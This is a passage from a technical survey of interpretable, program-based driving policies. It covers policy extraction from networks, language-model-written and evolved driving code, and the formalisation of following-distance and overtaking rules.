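| Search without inputs from the program's own laps | timeout | timeout |

The program was 13% slower than the network on the easier track and 45% slower on Aalborg. Without the sketch, the policy language allows so many programs that the search timed out before finding one that could finish, even with an oracle to imitate.

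The program steered much more smoothly than the network. The standard deviation of its steering commands was 0.13 on CG-Speedway-1 and 0.25 on Aalborg, compared with 0.60 and 0.90 for the network. Although the program learned by imitating the network, it is a formula with three constants and cannot reproduce the network's jerky commands.

Verma and colleagues also simulated faulty sensors by randomly blocking readings from RPM and TrackPos, the two sensors the program needs. When each reading had a 50% chance of being blocked, the program drove 1,976 metres on CG-Speedway-1 before crashing, and the network drove 21. On Aalborg, the program drove 1,477 metres and the network 71. At 90%, the program drove only 200 metres on CG-Speedway-1 and 287 on Aalborg, still more than ten times as far as the network.

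The program finished on all four tracks that neither driver had trained on, while the network crashed on every one. On Ruudskogen, the network crashed 3,232 metres into a 3,274-metre lap. Verma and colleagues took these results as evidence that programs transfer better to new environments.

They also proved limits on the program's output, including a limit on how abruptly it can change. They used symbolic inputs throughout, such as engine speed and track position, and left camera images to future work.

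### VIPER weights each example by the cost of a mistake

NDPS gives a wrong action on an empty straight the same weight as an equally wrong action in front of a wall. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, which gives more weight to the error in front of the wall. Its programs are decision trees in which each branching point compares one quantity with a threshold and each leaf contains an action.

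VIPER uses more of what the oracle has learned. Many reinforcement-learning methods estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the oracle afterwards. V(s) is the value of following the oracle from the start. The weight of a state is

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where the minimum is over the available actions. This is the loss from making the worst possible choice once. Suppose that on an empty road the future reward is 100 if the car keeps going and 98 if it brakes for no reason. The weight is 2. If the car is closing on a stationary lorry, the reward might be 95 for braking and 10 for keeping going, which gives a weight of 85. VIPER draws its training examples in proportion to these weights, so the lorry appears more than 40 times as often as the empty road.

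The loop otherwise resembles NDPS. The current tree drives, the oracle labels the states it reached, and a standard algorithm builds a new tree from all the data collected so far. After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER returns the best tree.

The weighting produces much smaller trees. VIPER needed 769 nodes to play Pong perfectly, while unweighted DAgger needed 7,967. Three nodes were enough to balance a pole on a cart. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are larger than their performance requires.

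A solver can easily check a tree with 769 nodes, but a person would find it hard to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that although one can always trace the tests that led to an action, nobody can work through a deep tree in their head. The paper also lists VIPER as limited to discrete actions such as "left" and "right". Bastani and colleagues did extract a tree for a simulated running robot with continuous controls, but it had 9,757 nodes, and they ran no driving experiments.

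### PROPEL lets the oracle and the program improve together

NDPS and VIPER train the network first, then keep it fixed while they extract a program from it. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) point out in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* that the best network may behave in ways that no short program can reproduce. Their method, PROPEL, alternates between neural and programmatic policies.

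PROPEL starts with a program π and adds a neural correction f, so the car's action in state s is π(s) + λf(s), where λ is a small number. Reinforcement learning improves f by gradient steps while the program stays fixed, so the program doesn't need to be differentiable. PROPEL then uses the combined policy as the oracle, searches for a new program that imitates it, and repeats. Because the correction is small, the oracle stays close to something a program can express.

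Verma and colleagues compared the methods on five TORCS tracks, with 25 training runs for each. The table gives the median best lap in seconds and, in brackets, the share of runs that ended in a crash. An entry of "Crash" means that more than half of the runs crashed.

| Driver | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | 313 (0%) | 323 (0%) | 244 (0%) | 340 (0%) | 403 (0%) |
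| Neural network | 79 (24%) | 90 (28%) | 101 (40%) | crash (68%) | crash (92%) |
| NDPS program | 108 (24%) | 127 (28%) | 163 (40%) | crash (68%) | crash (92%) |
| VIPER tree | 84 (24%) | 88 (28%) | 111 (40%) | crash (68%) | crash (92%) |
| PROPEL program | 94 (4%) | 119 (4%) | 147 (12%) | 125 (16%) | 257 (16%) |
| PROPEL tree | 78 (4%) | 79 (4%) | 110 (16%) | 119 (24%) | 236 (36%) |

On every track, the NDPS and VIPER programs have the same crash rate as the network. It seems that when the network failed to learn a track, the program copied from it failed too. The original NDPS experiments used only three trained models, too few to show this clearly.

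PROPEL was faster than the matching older method on every track and crashed far less often. Part of its reliability comes from starting with a hand-written PID controller that never crashed. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from trained networks instead, it also failed on several tracks. The trees were faster than the PID programs on every track but crashed more often on the three hardest ones.

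### Training a decision tree without an oracle

Paleja and colleagues object to copying a network into a tree at all, because the tree only approximates the network. They instead train Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs) directly from reward by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks.

The difficulty is that a yes-or-no test has no slope for a gradient to follow. Earlier researchers used soft tests, which return a probability:

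y = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(w·x − b)))

Here x is the list of input quantities, w their weights, b a threshold and α the steepness. Such a tree can be trained by gradient descent, but every test depends on every input, so it is hardly more readable than a network. After training, researchers would round the tree by keeping only the largest weight in each test and forcing the result to be yes or no. Rounding changes the policy, sometimes disastrously. In the lane-keeping task, a soft tree scored 465 before rounding and −43,526 after.

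An ICCT does the rounding during training. The tree always acts on the rounded tests, so the tree that drives after training is the same one that was rewarded during training. The training procedure treats the tests as soft only when it calculates gradients. For example, if a test has two inputs with weights 2 and 1 and a threshold of 1, rounding keeps only the first input, and the test becomes 2x₁ − 1 > 0, or x₁ > 0.5. Each leaf holds a short formula for the action, such as a steering angle, and the user decides how many inputs the formula may contain.

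Paleja and colleagues tested the trees on lane keeping and on three simulated traffic networks, where the goal is to keep the surrounding traffic flowing by controlling one car. The table shows average rewards, which are comparable only within a column. The copied trees learned from the largest neural network using DAgger.

| Policy | Lane keeping | Single-lane ring | Multi-lane ring | Figure of eight |
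|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied tree | 395 | 121.5 | 1,249 | 1,114 |
| ICCT, two inputs per leaf | 459 | 121.9 | 1,280 | 1,089 |
| Medium network | 468 | 121.8 | 1,240 | 1,078 |
| Largest network | 478 | 121.7 | 1,012 | 1,104 |

The headline claim is that ICCTs beat neural networks by up to 33% with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters. The 33% figure matches their advantage on the multi-lane ring over the average of three networks, one of which had 221 parameters and scored 646. Their advantage over the best of the three is about 3%. The parameter savings are relative to the largest network, which did worse on that task than the medium one. It would be fairer to conclude that small trees roughly match networks on these tasks, which is still a useful result. The copied tree had the highest score on the figure of eight, so copying also did better than the objection to it suggests.

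*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of learned drivers on a simulated stretch of the I-94 motorway in Michigan. The car had to join from a ramp, cross busy traffic and leave by a later exit. The simulator prevents actual crashes, so a "collision" means braking harder than 10 metres per second squared. Over ten test drives, a tree with four leaves and 49 parameters had no collisions, hard braking or unsafe lane changes. A network with 862 parameters also had none, while one with 71,426 parameters had one collision, two hard brakes and three unsafe lane changes.

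Four other trees in the same test made between 7 and 30 unsafe lane changes, and the number did not fall steadily as the trees got larger. The tree with eight leaves made 9. An engineer would have to train several trees and test each one. Ten drives are too few to show that any of them is safe.

In a study, 34 participants rated the trees as more interpretable than neural networks and checked them more quickly. Paleja and colleagues acknowledge that harder environments may need trees too large for ordinary users to follow, and that a formula for a steering angle may mean little to them anyway.

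### Do programs generalise better?

The results on the four unseen TORCS tracks became a standard argument for programs. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the programs did better simply because they drove more slowly, which makes a car more likely to get through an unfamiliar bend.

They tested this by training the same kind of network with a more cautious reward:

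reward = β × V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V × |d|

V is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track and d its distance from the centre line. The original experiments used β = 1, and Rajabpour and colleagues changed it to 0.5. For a car pointing straight along the track, the reward simplifies to V × (β − |d|). At d = 0.6, the original reward is 0.4V, which rises as the car speeds up, but the cautious reward (β = 0.5) is −0.1V, which rises as the car slows down.

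| Track | NDPS program | Original network | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crash | 1:48 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crash | 1:54 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:16 | crash | 3:13 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crash | 2:46 |

Of the networks that learned G-Track-1, 76% could finish G-Track-2 and 69% could finish E-Road. All the networks that learned Aalborg could finish both of its test tracks, and they were faster than the program on each. Neural networks can therefore generalise on this benchmark, and the original comparison did not separate the effect of the policy's form from the effect of the car's speed.

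The table leaves out the networks that never learned their training track. Only 13 of 30 learned G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 learned Aalborg. Counting every training run, about a third produced a network that could finish G-Track-2, and about a quarter produced one that could finish the Aalborg test tracks. All three NDPS programs finished, but the PROPEL experiments suggest that with more runs, some programs would have failed to finish.

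Those experiments also support the speed explanation. The hand-written controller averaged about 10 metres per second and never crashed on any of the five tracks. PROPEL's programs were faster than NDPS's and generalised imperfectly. Across 20 pairings of a training track with a different test track, the typical PROPEL program finished the test track in 10 pairings and the typical network in 2. In the two pairings where both finished, the network was faster. NDPS programs trained on Aalborg had completed Alpine 2, but most PROPEL programs trained on Aalborg crashed there. This pattern matches Rajabpour and colleagues' prediction that programs would stop generalising too if the search could optimise them as thoroughly as it optimises networks.

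Rajabpour and colleagues found a second confound in Karel, a grid world in which a simulated robot follows simple commands. The programs could sense only the neighbouring cells, while one of the original networks saw the whole grid. When they gave a simple network the same narrow view plus its own last action, it generalized from small grids to 100 × 100 ones with perfect scores on four of five tasks, compared with two for the earlier programs. Withholding misleading inputs can therefore help a network as well as a program.

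The result was less clear in a task where a car has to leave a parking space. The gap between the neighbouring cars was 12 to 13.5 units in training and 11 to 12 in the test. Two of 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, and none of 15 networks did. But the average success rates on the test were nearly equal, at 16% for programs and 18% for networks. The programs' average fell less from training to test, but it started much lower, at 26% compared with 86% for the networks.

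Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to have an advantage where a task needs a data structure that is hard for networks to learn. In a sparse maze, a program written by a language model found the goal every time, even when the maze grew from 20 × 20 to 100 × 100. A network with memory succeeded about 10% of the time. This comparison also has an information gap, because the program read the walls and the goal's position directly from the simulator, whereas the network apparently sensed only its immediate surroundings.

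In driving, a program sketch that permits only a few inputs and gentle control seems to help transfer, but an engineer can get some of the same benefit by restricting a neural network's inputs and changing its reward. The evidence no longer supports a general claim that programs transfer better because they are programs.

### A proof about the program does not cover the network

Imitation compares the program with the network on a finite set of inputs, and the two may differ on any other input. Suppose an engineer extracts the two-second braking rule from a network, and the rule and the network agree on a million recorded situations. The earlier proof still holds for the rule, but the network might fail to brake in the next situation.

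Extraction can also introduce a flaw that the network does not have. Bastani and colleagues trained a network to play a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle has to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen, and extracted a 31-node tree from it. Both played perfectly in 50 test games. An SMT solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. The network did not fail from that position. The researchers added one test at the top of the tree, and the solver proved that the repaired tree never loses. They could not tell whether the network loses from other positions.

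A proof about the program could carry over to the network if somebody first bounded the difference between their outputs. If the program's steering command never differs from the network's by more than 0.1, then any limit on steering that the program meets with 0.1 to spare also holds for the network. But proving that bound for every possible input means verifying the network, which extraction was supposed to avoid. The network in the NDPS experiments had three layers of 600 units, and Verma and colleagues knew of no tool at the time that could verify it in a reasonable time.

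The proof is therefore useful only if the extracted program does the driving. In the original TORCS experiments, that meant accepting slower laps.

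## Language models that write and revise driving programs

Verma and colleagues needed a trained network, a sketch and a long search to find their throttle program. A large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text and code, can write a similar controller in seconds. PID controllers and advice about following distances are common in its training data.

A language model gives the search a much better starting point. Symbolic regression had to try thousands of combinations before it found gap divided by speed, whereas a language model can use that ratio in its first draft. The program can also be ordinary Python, with loops, stored values and helper functions, so engineers no longer have to design a small language for each task. They still decide which quantities the program can read and which actions it can take, and these choices limit the program just as primitives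 did.

A language model can write plausible code that is wrong, so researchers run each program in a simulator, give the model a record of what happened and ask for a better version. This process changes the program but not the model's weights. Once the revisions end, the program drives without the language model.

### Translating a rule or inducing one

If a prompt contains the rule "stay two seconds behind the car in front" and the model returns "brake if the gap is below 2 times the speed", the model has translated a known rule into code without using any observations of driving. If the model instead starts with a constant of 1, the simulated car hits the one in front, and the model raises the constant to 2 after reading the record, this counts as induction because observed runs shaped the program. It is induction in a looser sense than fitting a program to a driver's actions, since the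 program is fitted to the outcomes of its own driving.

Most systems do some of both, and the finished code doesn't show which lines came from which. One way to estimate the share of each is to compare the first draft with the final version. *Learning and Transferring Closed-Loop Robot Software* (Kuroki, Kawaharazuka and Tang, 2026) did this for a simulated robot doing kitchen tasks. A coding model wrote a program for each task after seeing ten successful demonstrations, then revised it using records of its own attempts. The first drafts succeeded in 34 of 120 test cases and the selected revisions in 77, so more than half of the final successes depended on the revisions.

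Researchers can also specify executable code for a driving system themselves. *CodeWAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts a program inside a neural driving model to predict how the car will move under each candidate plan. The researchers specified the program's controller and vehicle model, and the program requires no training.

### ADRD's planner, coder and summariser

*ADRD* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, in three roles in a loop that revises a driving program. The program drives in highway-env, a simplified motorway simulator that supplies lanes, positions and speeds as numbers.

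1. The planner receives a description of the road, a list of driving rules and a desired style, such as cautious or aggressive. It writes tactics in plain English, each with a name, a condition, a priority and a series of steps. One tactic applies when the car ahead is much too close and getting closer quickly. It checks the neighbouring lanes for space, starting with the left, and changes lane if the traffic there makes this safe. Otherwise the car slows down.
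2. The coder turns the tactics into a Python function that reads the current situation and returns one of five actions: keep going, speed up, slow down, change left or change right.
3. The function drives in the simulator. After a collision, the testing module writes a report with the recent paths of the car and its neighbours.
4. The summariser reads the report, the tactics and the code, works out whether the tactic or the code was at fault, and sends advice to the planner or the coder. The loop then repeats.

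Separating faults in the tactic from faults in the code is useful because they need different fixes. For example, the car might move into the path of a faster vehicle coming from behind. If the tactic left out vehicles behind, it needs a new rule, but if it included them and the code checked only the gap in front, the code needs a bug fix.

Zeng and colleagues compared the resulting programs with two other drivers. The first, DiLu, uses a language model to make every decision during the drive, with three similar past experiences as a guide. The second is a neural network trained with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The table gives the mean safe driving time over 20 randomised scenarios for each setting.

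| Traffic | ADRD | DiLu | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lanes, density 2.0 | 25.15 s | 23.00 s | 10.90 s |
| 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 16.75 s | 16.00 s | 8.60 s |
| 6 lanes, density 3.0 | 13.55 s | 10.10 s | 5.50 s |

ADRD has the longest time in every row, but its lead over DiLu is small in the first two. In the middle row, the lead totals 15 seconds across all 20 runs, so a single lucky run could account for it. Zeng and colleagues report no measure of spread. The times are also short. At the lowest speed the simulator allows, a car covers only about 270 metres in 13.55 seconds.

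The advantage in speed is much clearer. DiLu took 12 to 15 seconds per decision, but the simulator requires one every second, so DiLu could drive only in a simulation that paused for it. ADRD avoids this delay because the language model writes the program beforehand, and the program took less than a millionth of a second per decision.

Zeng and colleagues trained PPO too briefly to support their conclusion that their result highlights the limits of reinforcement learning for driving decisions. The network trained for 90,000 decisions, which is 25 hours of driving at one decision per second. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave PPO a million steps to learn to land a simulated spacecraft, a task with eight inputs and four actions. The network also started with no knowledge of roads, whereas the language model started with whatever its training text had taught it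 and a prompt that included driving rules.

The simulated car also cannot brake to a stop. The "slow down" action selects the next lower of several fixed speeds between 20 and 40 metres per second, and has no effect at 20 (72 km/h). The planner's prompt describes this limit and suggests changing lanes when slowing down is not enough. There is therefore no reason for a program developed under these conditions to include an emergency stop.

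It is hard to tell how much of ADRD is induction. The prompt supplies both the hint about changing lanes and driving rules that the planner must follow. Zeng and colleagues give no driving time for the first draft, so their results don't separate what the collision reports contributed from what the model already knew. They do find that denser traffic and a more aggressive style lead to larger decision trees, which suggests that experience in the simulator adds conditions to the code.

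### Evolving a population of programs

ADRD improves one program at a time, so a bad revision can misdirect the whole search. Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs instead. The language model produces new programs by changing or combining old ones, the simulator scores them, and the best are kept for the next round. Older forms of evolutionary search change code at random, and most random changes break it. A language model can make purposeful changes, such as braking earlier before a bend.

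*Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tests this on Car Racing, a standard benchmark in which a car follows randomly generated tracks seen from above. The method keeps the 16 best programs and stores each with a short explanation of the idea behind the code, its score, and evidence of how the car behaved, such as images of the drive.

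The search picks parents by rank, with probability proportional to exp(−c × rank), so each step down the ranking reduces a program's chances by the same factor. Low-ranked programs can still be picked, which keeps the population varied. The language model then receives one of four instructions: write something fundamentally different, generalise from what several parents have in common, fix a weakness visible in the images, or adjust the important constants. Removing any one of these instructions lowered the Car Racing score by 10 to 14 points, on a scale where 100 means completing every track.

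Each run used 2,000 requests to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The table shows averages over five runs, with four training tracks and ten test tracks.

| Driver | Training tracks | Test tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| Evolution without images | 89.8 | 79.3 |
| Evolution with images | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| PPO network | 99.2 | 94.5 |

The evolved programs and the network are about equally good. The network's lead on the training tracks is small compared with the variation between runs, and the programs do better on the test tracks. Matching a well-trained network is a considerable improvement on the NDPS programs, which were slower than the network they imitated.

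The images made a large difference. Without them, the model received a program's low score but much less information about what had caused it. Guo and colleagues found a similar effect with the simulated spacecraft. Each method could make about 45 requests. Two that relied mainly on earlier code and scores earned average rewards of 9 and 6, while a third that also described failures and gave hints about the task earned 67. The results varied widely between runs, but both studies suggest that a description of what went wrong helps a language model more than a score does.

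The strength of the model also matters. When Hu and colleagues switched to GPT-5-mini, it matched the older model's final Car Racing score after 346 requests instead of 2,000. It also reached 100 without a starting program. This helps engineers but makes the results harder to interpret, because Car Racing is a public benchmark and a newer model may have seen more solutions to it during training. When a model needs fewer runs, more of the program probably comes from memorized solutions.

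### COvolve sets programs against environments

With fixed training tracks, a search can run out of mistakes to learn from. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) evolves the test environments as well. One language-model designer writes driving programs in Python, and another writes Python environments that make those programs fail. Both designers used GPT-5.2 in the main experiments.

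The driving experiment used the CARLA simulator. The car follows a fixed loop through a small town and controls its steering, throttle and brake. The program reads a symbolic state, which includes the nearest traffic light, the gap and time to collision for up to two cars ahead, and the positions of pedestrians. A drive succeeds if the car finishes the loop without a collision, a red-light violation or a timeout.

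In each round, the policy designer makes several new versions of the current program, each with one structural change, and keeps the version that does best in the newest environment. The system then tests every program in every environment created so far, with 100 drives for each pair. Next, the environment designer proposes several changes to the traffic and keeps the one that causes the most failures. Over time, it added heavier traffic, pedestrians who step out, cars ahead that brake suddenly, and parked vehicles that narrow the lane.

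A program adapted to the newest environment may perform worse in older ones. Sygkounas and colleagues therefore keep the old programs and choose one at random at the start of each drive. They set the odds to make the success rate in the worst environment as high as possible, which game theorists call a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium. Suppose program A succeeds in 90% of drives in light traffic and 20% among pedestrians, while program B succeeds in 40% and 80%. If the car uses A with probability p, its success rates are 0.4 + 0.5p in light traffic and 0.8 − 0.6p among pedestrians. Both rates are about 58% when p = 4/11. In its worse environment, A alone would succeed in 20% of drives and B alone in 40%.

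Choosing a program at random improves the average over many drives, but a passenger gets whichever program is chosen. To guarantee something about the vehicle, an engineer would have to show that it holds for every program in the mix.

Sygkounas and colleagues then tested the programs in a second CARLA town, which was not used in the search and has sharper turns, narrower lanes and more junctions. The lottery succeeded in 71% of drives, compared with 62% for the latest program alone and 13% for an equal mix of all programs. The last figure suggests that most of the earlier programs could barely drive there. The nine-point lead over the latest program is weak evidence for the lottery because it comes from only two complete runs of the search. Even at speeds of about 25 km/h, the lottery failed in 29% of drives.

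The gradual increase in difficulty seems to have been essential. The model failed consistently when the researchers asked it to write and revise a program directly for the hardest environment.

Part of the driving program directly translates the prompt, which gives the target speed and the order of priority: stop at red lights, then yield to pedestrians, then follow the car ahead, then cruise. Other parts appear to have developed through the search, including a routine for passing a parked car. This routine first distinguishes a vehicle parked at the kerb from one that has only stopped in the lane. If the oncoming lane is clear, it moves the car out by a limited amount, holds that position while alongside, and returns the car to the centre only after it has passed.

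That description comes from a summary by Sygkounas and colleagues, who call their final policies "too extensive to analyze line by line". This is a serious drawback for a method whose attraction is readable code. The selection rule rewarded success but not brevity, whereas the π-machine included an additional constant only when the benefit justified it.

More recent driving systems use language models in similar ways alongside neural networks. Coding models helped analyse execution records and revise code for *ROSE-Drive* (2026). *AgentMoT* (2026) refines a set of driving skills in response to failures.

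### Code fitted to the simulator or to the score

A search keeps any code that raises the score, including code that works only because of a quirk in the simulator or the scoring rule. Hu and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" for cases that look deliberate, where a program exploits a bug to gain unearned points. They argue that images of the drive help a model notice these cases, because the score alone does not reveal them.

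The problem can arise without a bug. ADRD measures safe driving time, which gives no credit for progress, so a program that parked might have scored best if highway-env had allowed the car to stop. COvolve prevents this by counting a timeout as a failure. Relying on a single score can also hide a choice between goals. Guo and colleagues' best spacecraft program landed successfully in 70% of attempts, compared with 60% for a PPO network, but its average reward was lower, at 144 versus 214.

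Another problem is that the ADRD and COvolve programs read positions and speeds directly from the simulator, while a real car has to estimate them from its sensors. Kuroki and colleagues measured how much similar information from a simulator helped in their kitchen tasks. Programs written with the simulator's labels for objects and their parts succeeded in 65% of test cases, compared with 35% without those labels and 22.5% with only camera images. They ran only one search per task and condition, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the 30-point drop without labels is hard to dismiss.

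Held-out scenarios are the usual defence against overfitting. They matter more when a search tries many programs, because some will do well by luck. Suppose a search produces 2,000 programs that each succeed in 80% of scenarios, and tests each program on ten random scenarios. The chance of passing all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so roughly 215 programs would get a perfect score, even though each would still fail in one out of five new scenarios on average.

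Kuroki and colleagues guarded against this by dividing their cases into three groups. The coding model saw full records from the training cases but only overall success rates from the validation cases, which determined the final choice of program. It never saw the test cases. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the gap between training and test tracks was 1.7 points for evolution with images and 10.5 points without them, so the programs written with less information about their failures were fitted more closely to the training tracks.

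Held-out scenarios reveal a program's dependence on something only if it differs between those scenarios and the ones used to develop the program. New tracks in Car Racing have the same physics and graphics as the old ones, and the second CARLA town has the same sensors and simulated vehicles as the first. If a program relies on brakes that respond instantly, that reliance will help it in both sets of scenarios.

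Adversarial environment design searches for failures more actively, but it has the same limit because it can only vary what the simulator represents. In COvolve, the same language model also writes both the program and the test environments, so a danger it overlooks when writing the program may also be missing from the tests.

An adversary that is too good at causing failures can also produce poor tests. *ScenePilot*, a method for generating difficult scenarios, responds to two problems with earlier generators: some create crashes that even an ideal driver could not avoid, and others concentrate on the weaknesses of one system. COvolve requires its environment designer to leave at least one workable way to drive the route. In *EvoDrive*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) use language models to evolve the scenario generators themselves. They warn that unconstrained agents tend to reduce competing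 goals to a single score, so test builders can also end up fitting to the score. Their system therefore keeps an archive of generators that strike different balances between causing failures and staying realistic.

### Stated properties and missing proofs

Proving a property would remove the dependence on chosen scenarios. COvolve's prompt states several properties, such as never applying the throttle and brake together and never crossing the stop line at a red light. A solver might be able to prove or refute the first from the code alone, because it concerns only the program's outputs, but the second also depends on how quickly the car can stop. If a solver found a counterexample, the language model could use it in the same way as a collision report, and some researchers do include this feedback in the search.

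The three driving studies, by Zeng and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Sygkounas and colleagues, evaluated their programs by running them, not by formal proof, and putting a rule in the prompt does not guarantee that the program will follow it. Hu and colleagues describe their approach as promising for "verifiable" policies, and Guo and colleagues say that their 59-line spacecraft program can be formally verified, but neither group reports a proof. The difficulty of a proof will depend partly on the form of the code. ADRD's function is essentially a decision tree, which a solver can handle well, but COvolve's programs store earlier observations and smooth their commands over time, so a proof would have to cover many time steps.

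A language model can also help write the property itself. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) used one to search for a formula that describes acceptable driving in nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives. The collection contains no drives labelled as bad, so the researchers made some by altering recorded drives, for instance to introduce speeding or tailgating. The search favours short formulas that the real drives satisfy and the altered ones break. It found a rule for stopping at red lights, minimum values for clearance and time to collision, and speed limits that depend on the lane. People specified whether higher or lower values of each quantity were worse, and the thresholds came from the data.

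Nukapotula and colleagues then used the formula to screen the actions of a neural driver in simulation. Collisions fell from 14 to 4, and total infractions fell from 20 to 7. The researchers define safety relative to the formula, which approximates the norms in the recordings. If the recorded drivers habitually followed other cars too closely, a formula fitted to their driving could allow the car to do the same.

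## Turning driving requirements into formulas

EvoPlan fits a formula to recorded driving. Engineers can instead start from traffic law, but legislators wrote it for people to interpret.

Germany's road traffic regulations, the StVO, require a driver "as a rule" to keep a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle ahead, enough to stop safely even if that vehicle suddenly brakes. To turn this into a formula, an engineer has to define the distance (from bumper to bumper, say) and choose a threshold for "sufficient". The threshold depends on how hard the vehicle ahead might brake, which the engineer has to assume. The engineer also has to decide whether the rule applies at every instant or allows a few seconds to drop back after someone cuts in. And "as a rule" implies exceptions, so some other rule must sometimes take priority. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty on which many countries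 base their traffic laws, does not clearly define how large a safe distance is either, as Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff (2016) point out in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*.

### A following distance with its assumptions written down

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care, developed for Mobileye. The aim is a car that never causes a collision. RSS does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car hemmed in on a busy motorway cannot escape if a neighbouring car swerves into it.

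For following, they consider the worst case that their assumptions allow. The front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes time to respond, may be accelerating meanwhile, and then brakes only as hard as the model obliges it to. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² ÷ (2 × b_r) − v_f² ÷ (2 × b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car's strongest acceleration during that time is a, its weakest braking afterwards is b_r, and the front car's strongest braking is b_f. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

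Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The response time is 1 second, the rear car accelerates by at most 2 m/s² and then brakes by at least 4 m/s², and the front car brakes by at most 8 m/s².

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| v_r × ρ | Distance the rear car covers before responding | 20 m |
| ½ × a × ρ² | Extra distance if it accelerates in that time | 1 m |
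| (v_r + a × ρ)² ÷ (2 × b_r) | Its braking distance from 22 m/s | 60.5 m |
| v_f² ÷ (2 × b_f) | The front car's braking distance, which is subtracted | 25 m |

The minimum gap is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. The induced two-second rule starts braking at 40 metres, which is too late under these assumptions. The rear car needs 81.5 metres to stop, but the 40-metre gap plus the 25 metres the front car travels while braking gives it only 65.

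RSS also specifies what the rear car must do once the gap is too small. During the response time, it can do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that, it must brake at b_r or more until the gap is safe again, and if it has stopped, it must stay stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked proof that this behaviour avoids collisions.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The next table keeps both cars at 20 metres per second.

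| Assumptions | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| As above | 56.5 m |
| Rear car brakes by at least 6 m/s² | 36.3 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 81.5 m |
| Response in 0.3 s with no acceleration, rear braking 10 m/s², front braking 10.5 m/s² | 7.0 m |

The last row uses the values from *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020). Two research groups can therefore both prove that a car "keeps a safe distance" while requiring gaps that differ by a factor of eight. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because the values determine what every driver may assume about the others. If regulators assume that the front car may brake very hard, the model covers more real cases but requires gaps too large for traffic to flow normally.

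The formula also assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear one, because it compares only where the two cars come to rest. Suppose the rear car is doing 30 m/s and brakes at 10 m/s², while the front car is doing 10 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s². With no response delay, the rear car stops after 45 metres and the front car after 50, so the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the rear car will hit the front car while both are still moving unless it starts more than 22 metres behind. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, use a separate formula for this case in their distance checker.

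### An overtaking rule in temporal logic

A following distance can be checked at a single moment, but overtaking is a sequence of moves. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences by adding a few operators to "and", "or", "not" and "if-then". G p means that p holds at every moment from now on, and F p means that p holds at some moment from now on. X p means that p holds at the next moment, and p U q means that p holds until q does.

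Rizaldi and colleagues translated part of the German overtaking rule into LTL. They first turned the legal text into formulas made of true-or-false statements such as "merging" ("codification"), then defined each statement in terms of positions and speeds ("concretisation"). For example, overtaking begins when the car first touches the lane divider. The return begins when the car touches the divider again and ends when it is entirely back in its original lane.

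| Legal requirement | Formula | Concrete meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Moving left must not endanger anyone behind | G (begin-overtaking → safe-distance-behind) | While moving left, the car keeps a safe distance from following vehicles in the left lane |
| The car must return "as soon as possible" | G (merging ↔ safe-to-return) | The return starts exactly when the gap to the overtaken vehicle is large enough |
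| The car must not obstruct the vehicle it overtakes | G (finish-overtaking → safe-distance-behind) | While returning, the car keeps a safe distance from that vehicle |

Rizaldi and colleagues tested the formulas on a simulated manoeuvre from an existing motion planner. The car satisfied the first and third formulas but broke the second, because the double arrow requires it to start returning at the instant it becomes safe to do so. They then tried a weaker version, G (merging → safe-to-return), which the car satisfied. However, a car that never returned to the right lane would also satisfy it.

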